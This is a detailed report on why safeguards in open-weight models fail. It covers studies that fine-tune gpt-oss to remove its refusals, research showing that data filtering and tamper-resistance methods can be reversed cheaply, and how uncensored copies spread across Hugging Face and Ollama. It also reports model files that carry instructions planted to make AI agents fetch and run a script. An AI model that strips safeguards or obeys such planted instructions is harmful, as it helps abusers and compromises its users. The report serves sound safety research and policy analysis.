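The extra training made a real difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the official gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the approximate score of human experts. The modified version still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did worse than o3 on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it was one point ahead. In further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the modified version performed about as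 well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's open model R1 with web access.

The hacking results were weaker. Extra training improved scores on professional-level security puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, none of the models, including o3, completed an attack without hints. The modified gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly and used its tools clumsily, and training on hacking did little to fix these problems.

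Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, without significantly advancing the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

The study is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance. It reports compliance and retained ability, but not the smallest budget an attacker would need to remove the refusals, and the budget it assumes is not an estimate of that minimum. The study is mainly useful because it treats the refusals as already lost. That is a sensible assumption for a model nobody can recall, and a developer that tests only the official version learns little about what a determined attacker will end up with.

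### Criticisms of the test

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight and another partly addressed. All six recommendations that METR considered most urgent led to at least some change, including corrections to a biology test that had overstated the models' performance.

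METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for the "High" level, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they have to rely on OpenAI's statement that o3 was below the "High" threshold.

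The terms of the review were also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

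METR also noted that OpenAI's threat model left out attackers who build on someone else's retraining. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, giving less wealthy people a starting point they could not have afforded to create.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Each of these could make the estimate too low. But they also gave the rival open models no comparable extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

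A worst-case estimate also goes out of date. The gpt-oss model was found to be no worse than its rivals in August 2025, but attackers may be able to do more with the same weights later, because they will have better training methods and tools than OpenAI had then.

### The tests that developers do not publish

OpenAI's study had faults, but almost no other developers reported a similar one. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3, and found a test of deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss. They found no such tests in the reports for a group of image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX. No developer in either group, OpenAI included, reported training its model to resist tampering.

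Casper and colleagues point out that some developers may have run tests without reporting them. But a customer choosing between two open models cannot compare unpublished results, and a developer gets little credit for safeguards that last longer than a rival's. Casper and colleagues worry that this rewards superficial safeguards, which look good in tests of the official version but stop working soon after release.

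In 2026 Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, proposed that any developer releasing the weights of a frontier model should first try to remove the model's safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or none at all. Hadley supports open models in general and estimates that a competent team could test a given model in a few weeks. He says he knows of no major open release for which such a test has been published, but OpenAI has published one.

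One objection is that if all 21 models in one study failed, the public learns very little from another failure. A useful report would therefore have to include how much effort it took to remove the restrictions and which abilities remained afterwards, since these distinguish a model that an amateur can strip in an evening from one that takes a skilled team a month. It would also have to show that the developer made a serious attempt to remove them, because a weak attack can easily produce a reassuring result.

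Developers may also fear that a detailed report would serve as a manual. OpenAI addressed this by describing its methods only in outline and not releasing the modified weights. Other developers could publish their results in the same way.

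## Removing dangerous material from training data

Refusals are easy to remove from a model because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Training on a few examples of compliance can be enough to remove the wrapper, since the model doesn't have to learn anything new. If the developer kept the material out of the training data, an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model, which takes more text and more training.

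### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how much harder this makes an attack. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to train a language model without knowledge of biology useful for weapons. They used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

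They screened the training documents in two stages. First, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of them to need another check. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then examined the rest so that harmless articles that mentioned pathogens could stay. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the new language model, and the whole screening took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

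The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed every document that the key terms had flagged, without using the classifier. This cut 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end. A milder version used the classifier on the final set and removed 4.96% of it. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so any difference between them came from the content of the training data rather than the amount.

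For comparison, the team added safeguards to the finished unfiltered model. One was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on an unwanted subject, while keeping its activity the same for other text. Another version added latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behaviour and then train the model against it.

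The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, whose questions each have four possible answers. Guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the options side by side.

On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking reduced the score further. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, these were fairly weak models, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

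### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training each model on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with added safeguards. The filtered models were relatively weak only against an attack on the model's internal activity, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version.

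A test with harmless text gives the clearest evidence that filtering and circuit breaking work differently. Training the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The articles could not have supplied the knowledge of biological threats, so the circuit-broken models must have contained it all along.

The team also tried to fill the gap in the training data with documents containing deliberately false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

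*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a training run of ten thousand steps at about $50, and estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and obtaining it may be the larger expense. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. That figure includes the tests, which an attacker would not need, so it probably overstates the cost of collecting the text.

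### Filtering viruses out of protein models

In some fields, the data left out of training is freely available. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. Some developers of open biological models have left out viral data as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them also at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this protection lasts.

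The researchers trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

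Filtering harmed performance on viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins, especially in larger models. The mutation task measured how well each model's ranking matched laboratory results, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest. Among models trained with all viruses filtered out, the difference was only 0.071. On other proteins, it was about 0.23 for both kinds of model.

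The damage was uneven, however. In the 3-billion-weight model, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the loss in filling in viral proteins, and they were the only virus family with a clear loss on the mutation task. Protection against other viruses could therefore be much weaker than the average suggests.

The protection was also cheap to undo. The team trained the filtered models on the sequences they had missed. The two smallest models had caught up with their unfiltered counterparts at filling in proteins by the first check, at 500 steps. The largest took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. At every size, recovery took less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. The retraining slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but not enough to deter anyone who wanted the viral abilities.

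Training on permitted data restored some of the lost ability. The researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, which closed 63% of the original gap between its score for viral mutations and the unfiltered model's. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored higher. Further training on Wikipedia had no such effect on the language models, perhaps because its articles had little to do with the missing subject. Legitimate users usually fine-tune on data from a related field, which may be a harder test of filtering than Wikipedia.

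Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering. None of the scores measures how dangerous a model is. Recovery cost more in larger models, so the cost might become an obstacle in much bigger ones, but it was only $79 for the largest model tested. The team concludes that developers may need to control access to the models or the data, in addition to filtering.

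### Making the gap harder to fill

Filters that remove whole documents are imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of its target material, but it discarded over 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it removed was harmless.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much computation. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth as much. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, but had no measurable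 effect on its knowledge of less related subjects.

It was also harder to undo. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as to reverse RMU, a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by pushing its internal activity on a subject towards randomness. Filtering whole documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as RMU, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, before it has learned enough facts to pass an exam.

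Another approach trains the model to be worse at predicting the removed documents. Casper and colleagues had suggested that methods for resisting tampering might work better during the main training run than after it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage rose from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest, so the method may work better still at larger sizes. But two million tokens is perhaps a few hundred research papers, which is not much to collect. These counts are not comparable with the 305 million tokens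 in Deep Ignorance, because Glarou and Jaggi also measured text prediction in much smaller models.

Developers could also confine dangerous knowledge to a chosen set of weights during training and delete those weights before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that this can still work when some harmful examples are mislabeled, which a filter would miss. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted users.

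### Hardening a finished model

All these methods have to be applied during training, so they can't help a developer whose model is already trained. Several techniques try to make a finished model resist tampering, and outside researchers have tested the main ones. The harm scores below run from 0 to 1, as in Hossain and colleagues' tests of 21 models.

| Method | How it works | Tested by | Result |
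|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Simulates tampering during training and teaches the model to withstand it | Hossain and colleagues | Average harm after malicious tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model, with no effect in two others |
| CRL | Extends circuit breaking by separating the internal activity for harmful and harmless text more sharply | Hossain and colleagues | Average harm after malicious tampering was 0.85, the same as without it |
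| Circuit breaking | Scrambles internal activity on the unwanted subject | O'Brien and colleagues | Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid it |
| RMU | Pushes internal activity on the subject towards randomness | Rathi and Radford | An attacker needed 13 times less text to undo it than to undo token filtering |

The last two results come from researchers who were arguing for filtering, but Hossain and colleagues had no such stake, and their results were no more encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier outside tests had found that it made models less fluent and resisted fine-tuning poorly. Casper and colleagues also report a trade-off between resistance and general knowledge, and think there may be fundamental limits to what further training can remove from a finished model.

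Hardening can still help a filtered model. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the combination resisted a wider range of attacks than either method alone.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

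This is a limited problem because a person who can supply the right passage, or find it with a search tool, already has the information. The model could still explain it or combine it with other material. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and models may likewise search better in subjects they were trained on, but Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this in large models.

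Partial filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, in addition to filtering out hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. The two then did about equally well on biology. This doesn't show that complete removal would fail. If a fact appears in a hundred documents and the developer discards half of them, the model can still learn it from the other fifty.

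Filtering also works poorly on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They tentatively suggest that a model can be abusive, or willing to help with a crime, without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents. Developers therefore still need refusal training, and missing knowledge need not interfere with it. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions at least as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with whole-document filtering learned this badly and refused many harmless questions on other subjects.

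Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering protects more durably when it covers an entire scientific or engineering field than when it targets a niche topic. It is still unclear whether filtering can keep a model from helping with hacking, because attackers can learn to exploit flaws from the same text that teaches programmers to find and repair them. Removing that text would probably make the model worse at writing secure software, which few developers would want.

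### Why image models are different

An image model can combine two harmless abilities into a harmful one, which is why Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Removing only illegal images is not enough, so a developer also has to remove some lawful ones.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children, rather than sexual content, from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for sexual images of children. The best of more than 20 detection methods found about 94% of the pictures of children, which would still leave millions in the largest datasets. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the other pictures. Filtering made the stand-in somewhat harder to produce, but fine-tuning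 removed most of that difficulty.

Better detection would not have solved the problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after the release of the model they were testing. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried. After brief fine-tuning on pictures of the character, the model could draw it and add glasses. They conclude that filtering out a concept gives limited protection to closed models and "no protection to open-weight models".

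The contrast with Deep Ignorance makes sense, because a few pictures give a model most of what it needs to draw a new character, but a few pages are not enough to teach virology. A developer could remove all pictures of people from the training data, as one earlier team did, but most users would have little use for an image model that cannot draw a person. Even the narrower filter made one model worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of the playground pictures had children in them.

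Developers can also try to erase a concept from an image model after training. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a test of such methods, notes that fine-tuning on a few examples can bring an erased concept back. The paper interprets this as a sign that the methods mainly break the link between the words and the image, and leave much of the concept in the model.

Erased concepts can return even when nobody is trying to restore them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that common kinds of fine-tuning, such as teaching a model a new subject or style, can weaken or reverse the erasure. They traced part of the problem to components that change little during fine-tuning and tend to drift back towards their original behaviour. Their remedy makes the erasing changes elsewhere in the model, and they report that erased concepts then return less readily. However, they designed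 the method for users who fine-tune on unrelated subjects, and someone who wants the concept back can train the model on pictures of it.

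## How uncensored copies spread and what hosting sites can do

Most people who want an uncensored model don't have to remove any restrictions themselves, because thousands of altered models are already on hosting sites. One person alters an official release and uploads the result. Others compress it, convert it to a more convenient format and upload it again. A hosting site can delete any of these files, but it has to find every copy to remove the model from the site.

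### From a maker to an application

10a Labs traced this chain for language models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. On Hugging Face, it found 3,471 originals from at least 1,055 makers and 8,164 compressed copies from at least 1,011 accounts. The two groups are mostly different people, since only 24% of the makers also published compressed copies. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model.

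The compressed copies matter because the originals are often too big for an ordinary computer. A typical model stores each weight in 16 bits, so 8 billion weights take up about 16 GB. Rounding each weight to about 4 bits shrinks the file to about 4 GB, which fits on many laptops, usually with only a small loss of accuracy. The person making the copy also converts it to a format, such as GGUF, that popular programs can open. Neither step requires knowing how to remove refusals.

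Many applications then get their model through Ollama, a free program that runs models on the user's own machine and can download them from its own online library with a single command. In the study, the instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use Hartford's Dolphin models, which Ollama's library offers by default.

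10a Labs concludes that ease of installation drives the growth in applications more than the number of uploads does. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, as Ollama's library matured and several months before uploads of uncensored models took off. This timing fits the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because AI coding tools also improved substantially in 2025 and made small applications of every kind easier to write.

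### How reliable the counts are

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific makers. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories (the pages that hold a model's files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them into originals, compressed copies, merged models, malicious datasets and false alarms, which made up about 30%. A similar search of GitHub started with 44,705 repositories and ended with the 1,643 applications.

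Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. This is probably a bigger problem for the application labels, which depend on what somebody meant to do, than for the model labels, since many models' names indicate that they are uncensored.

There are reasons besides GPT-5 to be careful with the study's most alarming figure, that 25% of the applications are explicitly malicious. This category covers tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include lawful erotica. The study calls the other 75% ambiguous and reports no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents can count as ambiguous if it uses an uncensored model. Most of the applications also seem to be little used. Together they had just over 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes,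 or about seven each. The 25% is therefore a share of published applications, and is weak evidence of how much harm people do with them.

The study also missed some models and applications because it did not cover private repositories or the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, and because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search. But it counted repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so the same model can appear many times. 10a Labs cites two earlier counts, of 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models, which used different methods. Its own total, including copies, merges and datasets, was 12,360. The number depends on the definition, but it is around ten thousand.

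### What happens when a site deletes the original

The study found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but popular makers' models are copied far more often. One of these makers, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other accounts made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of them, more than nine per original. The remaining makers averaged just under two per original.

If Hugging Face deleted huihui-ai's account, the 192 originals would disappear, but the 1,800 copies would remain because each is a complete model that runs without the original. Applications that use those copies would keep working. The deletion would mainly inconvenience people who want to modify the models further, since compressed copies are less suitable for that.

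Suppose the site instead deleted the three accounts that made the most compressed copies, 52% of the total. If they also made 52% of the copies of huihui-ai's models, about 860 of those would remain, or more than four per original on average. Across the whole study, 3,959 copies would remain for 3,471 originals. Some less popular models would probably have no compressed copy left, at least until somebody made another, but the popular ones would still be easy to get.

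A case from November 2026 shows that a copy can remain available after a deletion even when the file is clearly harmful. The security firm Malspark found five Hugging Face repositories whose model files contained attacks on the people who downloaded them. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained instructions meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script. At least four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Hugging Face disabled all five, but on 29 November KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, where the page showed 173 downloads.

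KIberblick identified the file by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. Hosting sites could share the hashes of files they remove and check new uploads against them. This would have caught the file on Ollama, but it would do much less against uncensored models in general, because compressing a model slightly differently produces a different hash.

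### Automation and the number of uploads

People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, when Weidmann's program Heretic came into use. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of people who had ever made one grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About half of Heretic users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning.

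Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. At 338 new originals a month, the other 46% would be about 155 a month, still well above the old rate, so something else was probably raising output too, perhaps the growing choice of good open models to modify. This is uncertain because 21% of the originals in the study give no sign of how their makers altered them.

Even so, a small team at a large hosting site could look at every new uncensored model, though deciding which ones to remove would be harder. Uploads of these models to Hugging Face peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, or about 30 to 35 a day.

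### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. Neither clause mentions removing a model's refusals. An uncensored model will answer questions about poetry as readily as ransomware, so it is not obvious that it was "designed" for hacking.

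Hugging Face's policy would allow it to go further and remove most uncensored models. One clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*, lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. Another, which appears to apply to Australian users, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists the penalties, which include removing content and closing accounts. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, because of the model's general character.

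In practice, Hugging Face relies heavily on other people to find problems. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company called consent a core value and said it wanted users and authors to resolve disputes together, with the company "intervening only when necessary". According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This works poorly for a woman who finds a model of herself, because her complaint could draw more attention to it, though it may suit a complaint about a broken file. The company also accepts reports by email.

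Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans look for code that could damage the downloader's device, and do not show whether a model will help the downloader attack someone else.

### One removal and many survivors

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it as altered for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the AI publication Transformer, found many similar models still on the site a month later. The same maker still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. In the maker's own tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account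 offered a version described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its creators said they had tested by generating working ransomware.

Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others. A site might reasonably treat a model advertised for attacks differently from one that is simply unrestricted, but that rule would not explain why the model with the ransomware claim stayed up. It would also be easy to evade, because the maker of a banned model can upload the same weights under a less provocative name without making them less useful to a criminal.

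GitHub, which hosts the applications, has published a more detailed test for some AI tools. Under its synthetic media rules, it considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give users. Disguising all of these is harder than changing a name. GitHub explicitly allows security research material that has both good and bad uses, because it thinks publishing this material benefits defenders overall. It intervenes only in rare cases of widespread abuse.

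Researchers disagree about whether these models belong on Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that the collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that mass distribution makes it much easier for everyone else. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, and that Woodward agrees security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, would like a middle way that lets people customise models without removing every safeguard.

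Nobody in this argument has good figures on who downloads the models. If Weidmann is right about the demand, a ban would mostly affect researchers and hobbyists. It could still be justified, because a few criminals could do enough damage to outweigh a small convenience to many others.

Hugging Face may soon have more money for moderation. On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, said it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. NVIDIA promised to keep the site open to every model builder and said it could help improve safety and model evaluation, but it did not mention uncensored models. The 6,500 or so models that carried tags such as "uncensored" in July would be roughly 0.2% of the more than 3 million on the site, so removing them would hardly affect its size. But NVIDIA has good reasons to keep developers happy, and many of them dislike restrictions.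 It is the site's largest contributor of open models and benefits when more people run AI on their own hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push beyond chips into the software and tools that AI developers use.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, is one site that has carried out a mass removal. It used to allow adapters that reproduce a real person's likeness, although it prohibited sexual images of real people. Hawkins and colleagues found that many of the adapters' descriptions suggested sexual use anyway.

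In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, then deleted at least 50,000 models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, it imposed the ban under pressure from card-payment processors, which did not want to be associated with this material. The risk of losing card payments persuaded Civitai to go further than it had in response to reports of abuse.

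Payment companies are blunt regulators, though. They act to protect their own businesses, and the people affected have no obvious way to appeal. The vast majority of the deleted models were of female celebrities, but two were of Vladimir Putin, which somebody might have wanted for satire. Payment companies also have little power over people who share files for free.

Civitai had given uploaders notice of the ban, and users organised on Discord to save the models before they disappeared. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model". A separate website showed which file was which. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes a general pattern in which such models "migrate rather than disappear".

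But the same figures suggest that the ban had some effect. Two months later, about a tenth of the deleted models had turned up on Hugging Face. More may have reappeared since, or gone to places where journalists did not look. Still, people could no longer find a particular model by typing a celebrity's name into a well-known site. This would hardly slow a committed user who knew about the archive, but it would probably deter some merely curious people.

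Hugging Face's response was slow and partial. Transformer sent the company a list of models made for sexual images of celebrities, which violated the site's rule against sexual content created without consent. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models, left others up and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson asked people who found such content to report it. A year later, a European watchdog found that only 3% of the image tools it examined on Hugging Face had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

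### Acting on the largest redistributors

A few accounts do much of the copying of language models, which suggests a different approach for them. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain and argues that changes at a few accounts would affect the supply more than action against makers. The makers are more scattered, although less so than 10a Labs implies, since 22 of them published 31% of the originals.

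The largest account, mradermacher, produced 2,905 compressed copies, or 36% of the total. It takes public requests and has received about 3,000. If Hugging Face asked it to refuse requests for models advertised for hacking and it agreed, that could prevent many copies. The second largest account, Triangle104, chose what to copy by searching for words associated with uncensored models, so action against it would be the easiest to justify.

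The third account belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, 364 of which the study identified as uncensored. Deleting the account would therefore remove dozens of other models for each uncensored one. The fourth belongs to a community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers, and most of the models it publishes are not uncensored either.

The study's figures on this point are also uncertain. It reports that uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 6% of the student's. But 364 out of 26,000 is about 1.4%, so the percentages may cover only part of what each account published. If so, mradermacher may also serve far more ordinary users than the 80% figure suggests. Hugging Face would need to check this before closing such an account.

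The copies could also move elsewhere. Civitai's users moved thousands of files within two months, and compressing a language model is routine work that another account could take over. If the work shifted to ModelScope or private channels, a study like this one would show the drop in supply on Hugging Face but not the increase elsewhere. Hugging Face would also lose what little oversight it has of the copies that moved, such as malware scans and the ability to respond to complaints.

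A narrower approach would avoid most of these problems. When Hugging Face decides that a particular model breaks its rules, it could remove the known copies at the same time and tell Ollama and other sites. Many copies name the model they came from, so those would be easy to find, although uploaders could start leaving the name out. This approach would not affect ordinary models or most uncensored ones, and it would make removing a model advertised for attacks more effective than it was in October. It would not stop a capable criminal who already has a copy or can make one.

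Triangle104, a large redistributor, disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models after 10a Labs had finished collecting its data. The study doesn't explain why. The disappearance is the only test so far of action against a large redistributor, and it is a partial one. The study says that the account's 936 copies still exist elsewhere, but doesn't report how many survived or how many people still download them. Checking would be fairly easy, since 10a Labs already has a list of the models. If other accounts had replaced most of them within a few weeks, closing the other large redistributors would achieve little.

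## Sexual abuse images made with open image models

Sexual images are the best documented harm from open models. Most of the victims are women and girls, and some are survivors of child abuse whose pictures have circulated for years. The images are still hard to count because a person who runs a model at home leaves no record. Researchers have to rely on evidence such as published model files, requests to public tools and images that turn up online.

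### Almost 35,000 models of real people

The largest count of model files comes from Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They first collected every model on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", since nearly all of these were made to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, about 80% of them adapters. Users had downloaded the models 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022.

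The tag included people other than film stars. Over 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads were still concentrated on famous people. The 100 most popular models, 97 of which depicted women, account for about a tenth of all downloads. Of the 2,804 accounts that had published such a model, half had published only one, and one had published 975.

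Because uploaders choose their own tags, the researchers also labelled a smaller set by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, dropped the little-used ones, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They found 2,083 whose names or descriptions referred to a real person, either by name or through a character the person had played. Judging by the names, 2,008 of these (96%) depicted women. The 96% figure comes from this hand-labelled set, although the paper's abstract applies it to deepfake models in general. The top-100 result suggests that the full collection would be similar.

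Of the Flux models, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion models. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. People probably made more of these adapters because the base model was better, although the timing alone can't prove it.

The descriptions are less useful for telling what people wanted the models for, because Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people and uploaders who had them in mind had a good reason not to say so. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models, but some people would use that word for any attractive actor. Fewer than 0.5% had the tags "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Of the 2,083 models of real people that the researchers labelled by hand, 257 also had names that suggested sexual content, usually because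 the woman depicted had worked in pornography. A few descriptions were more open, including one that said the model had a sexual training set.

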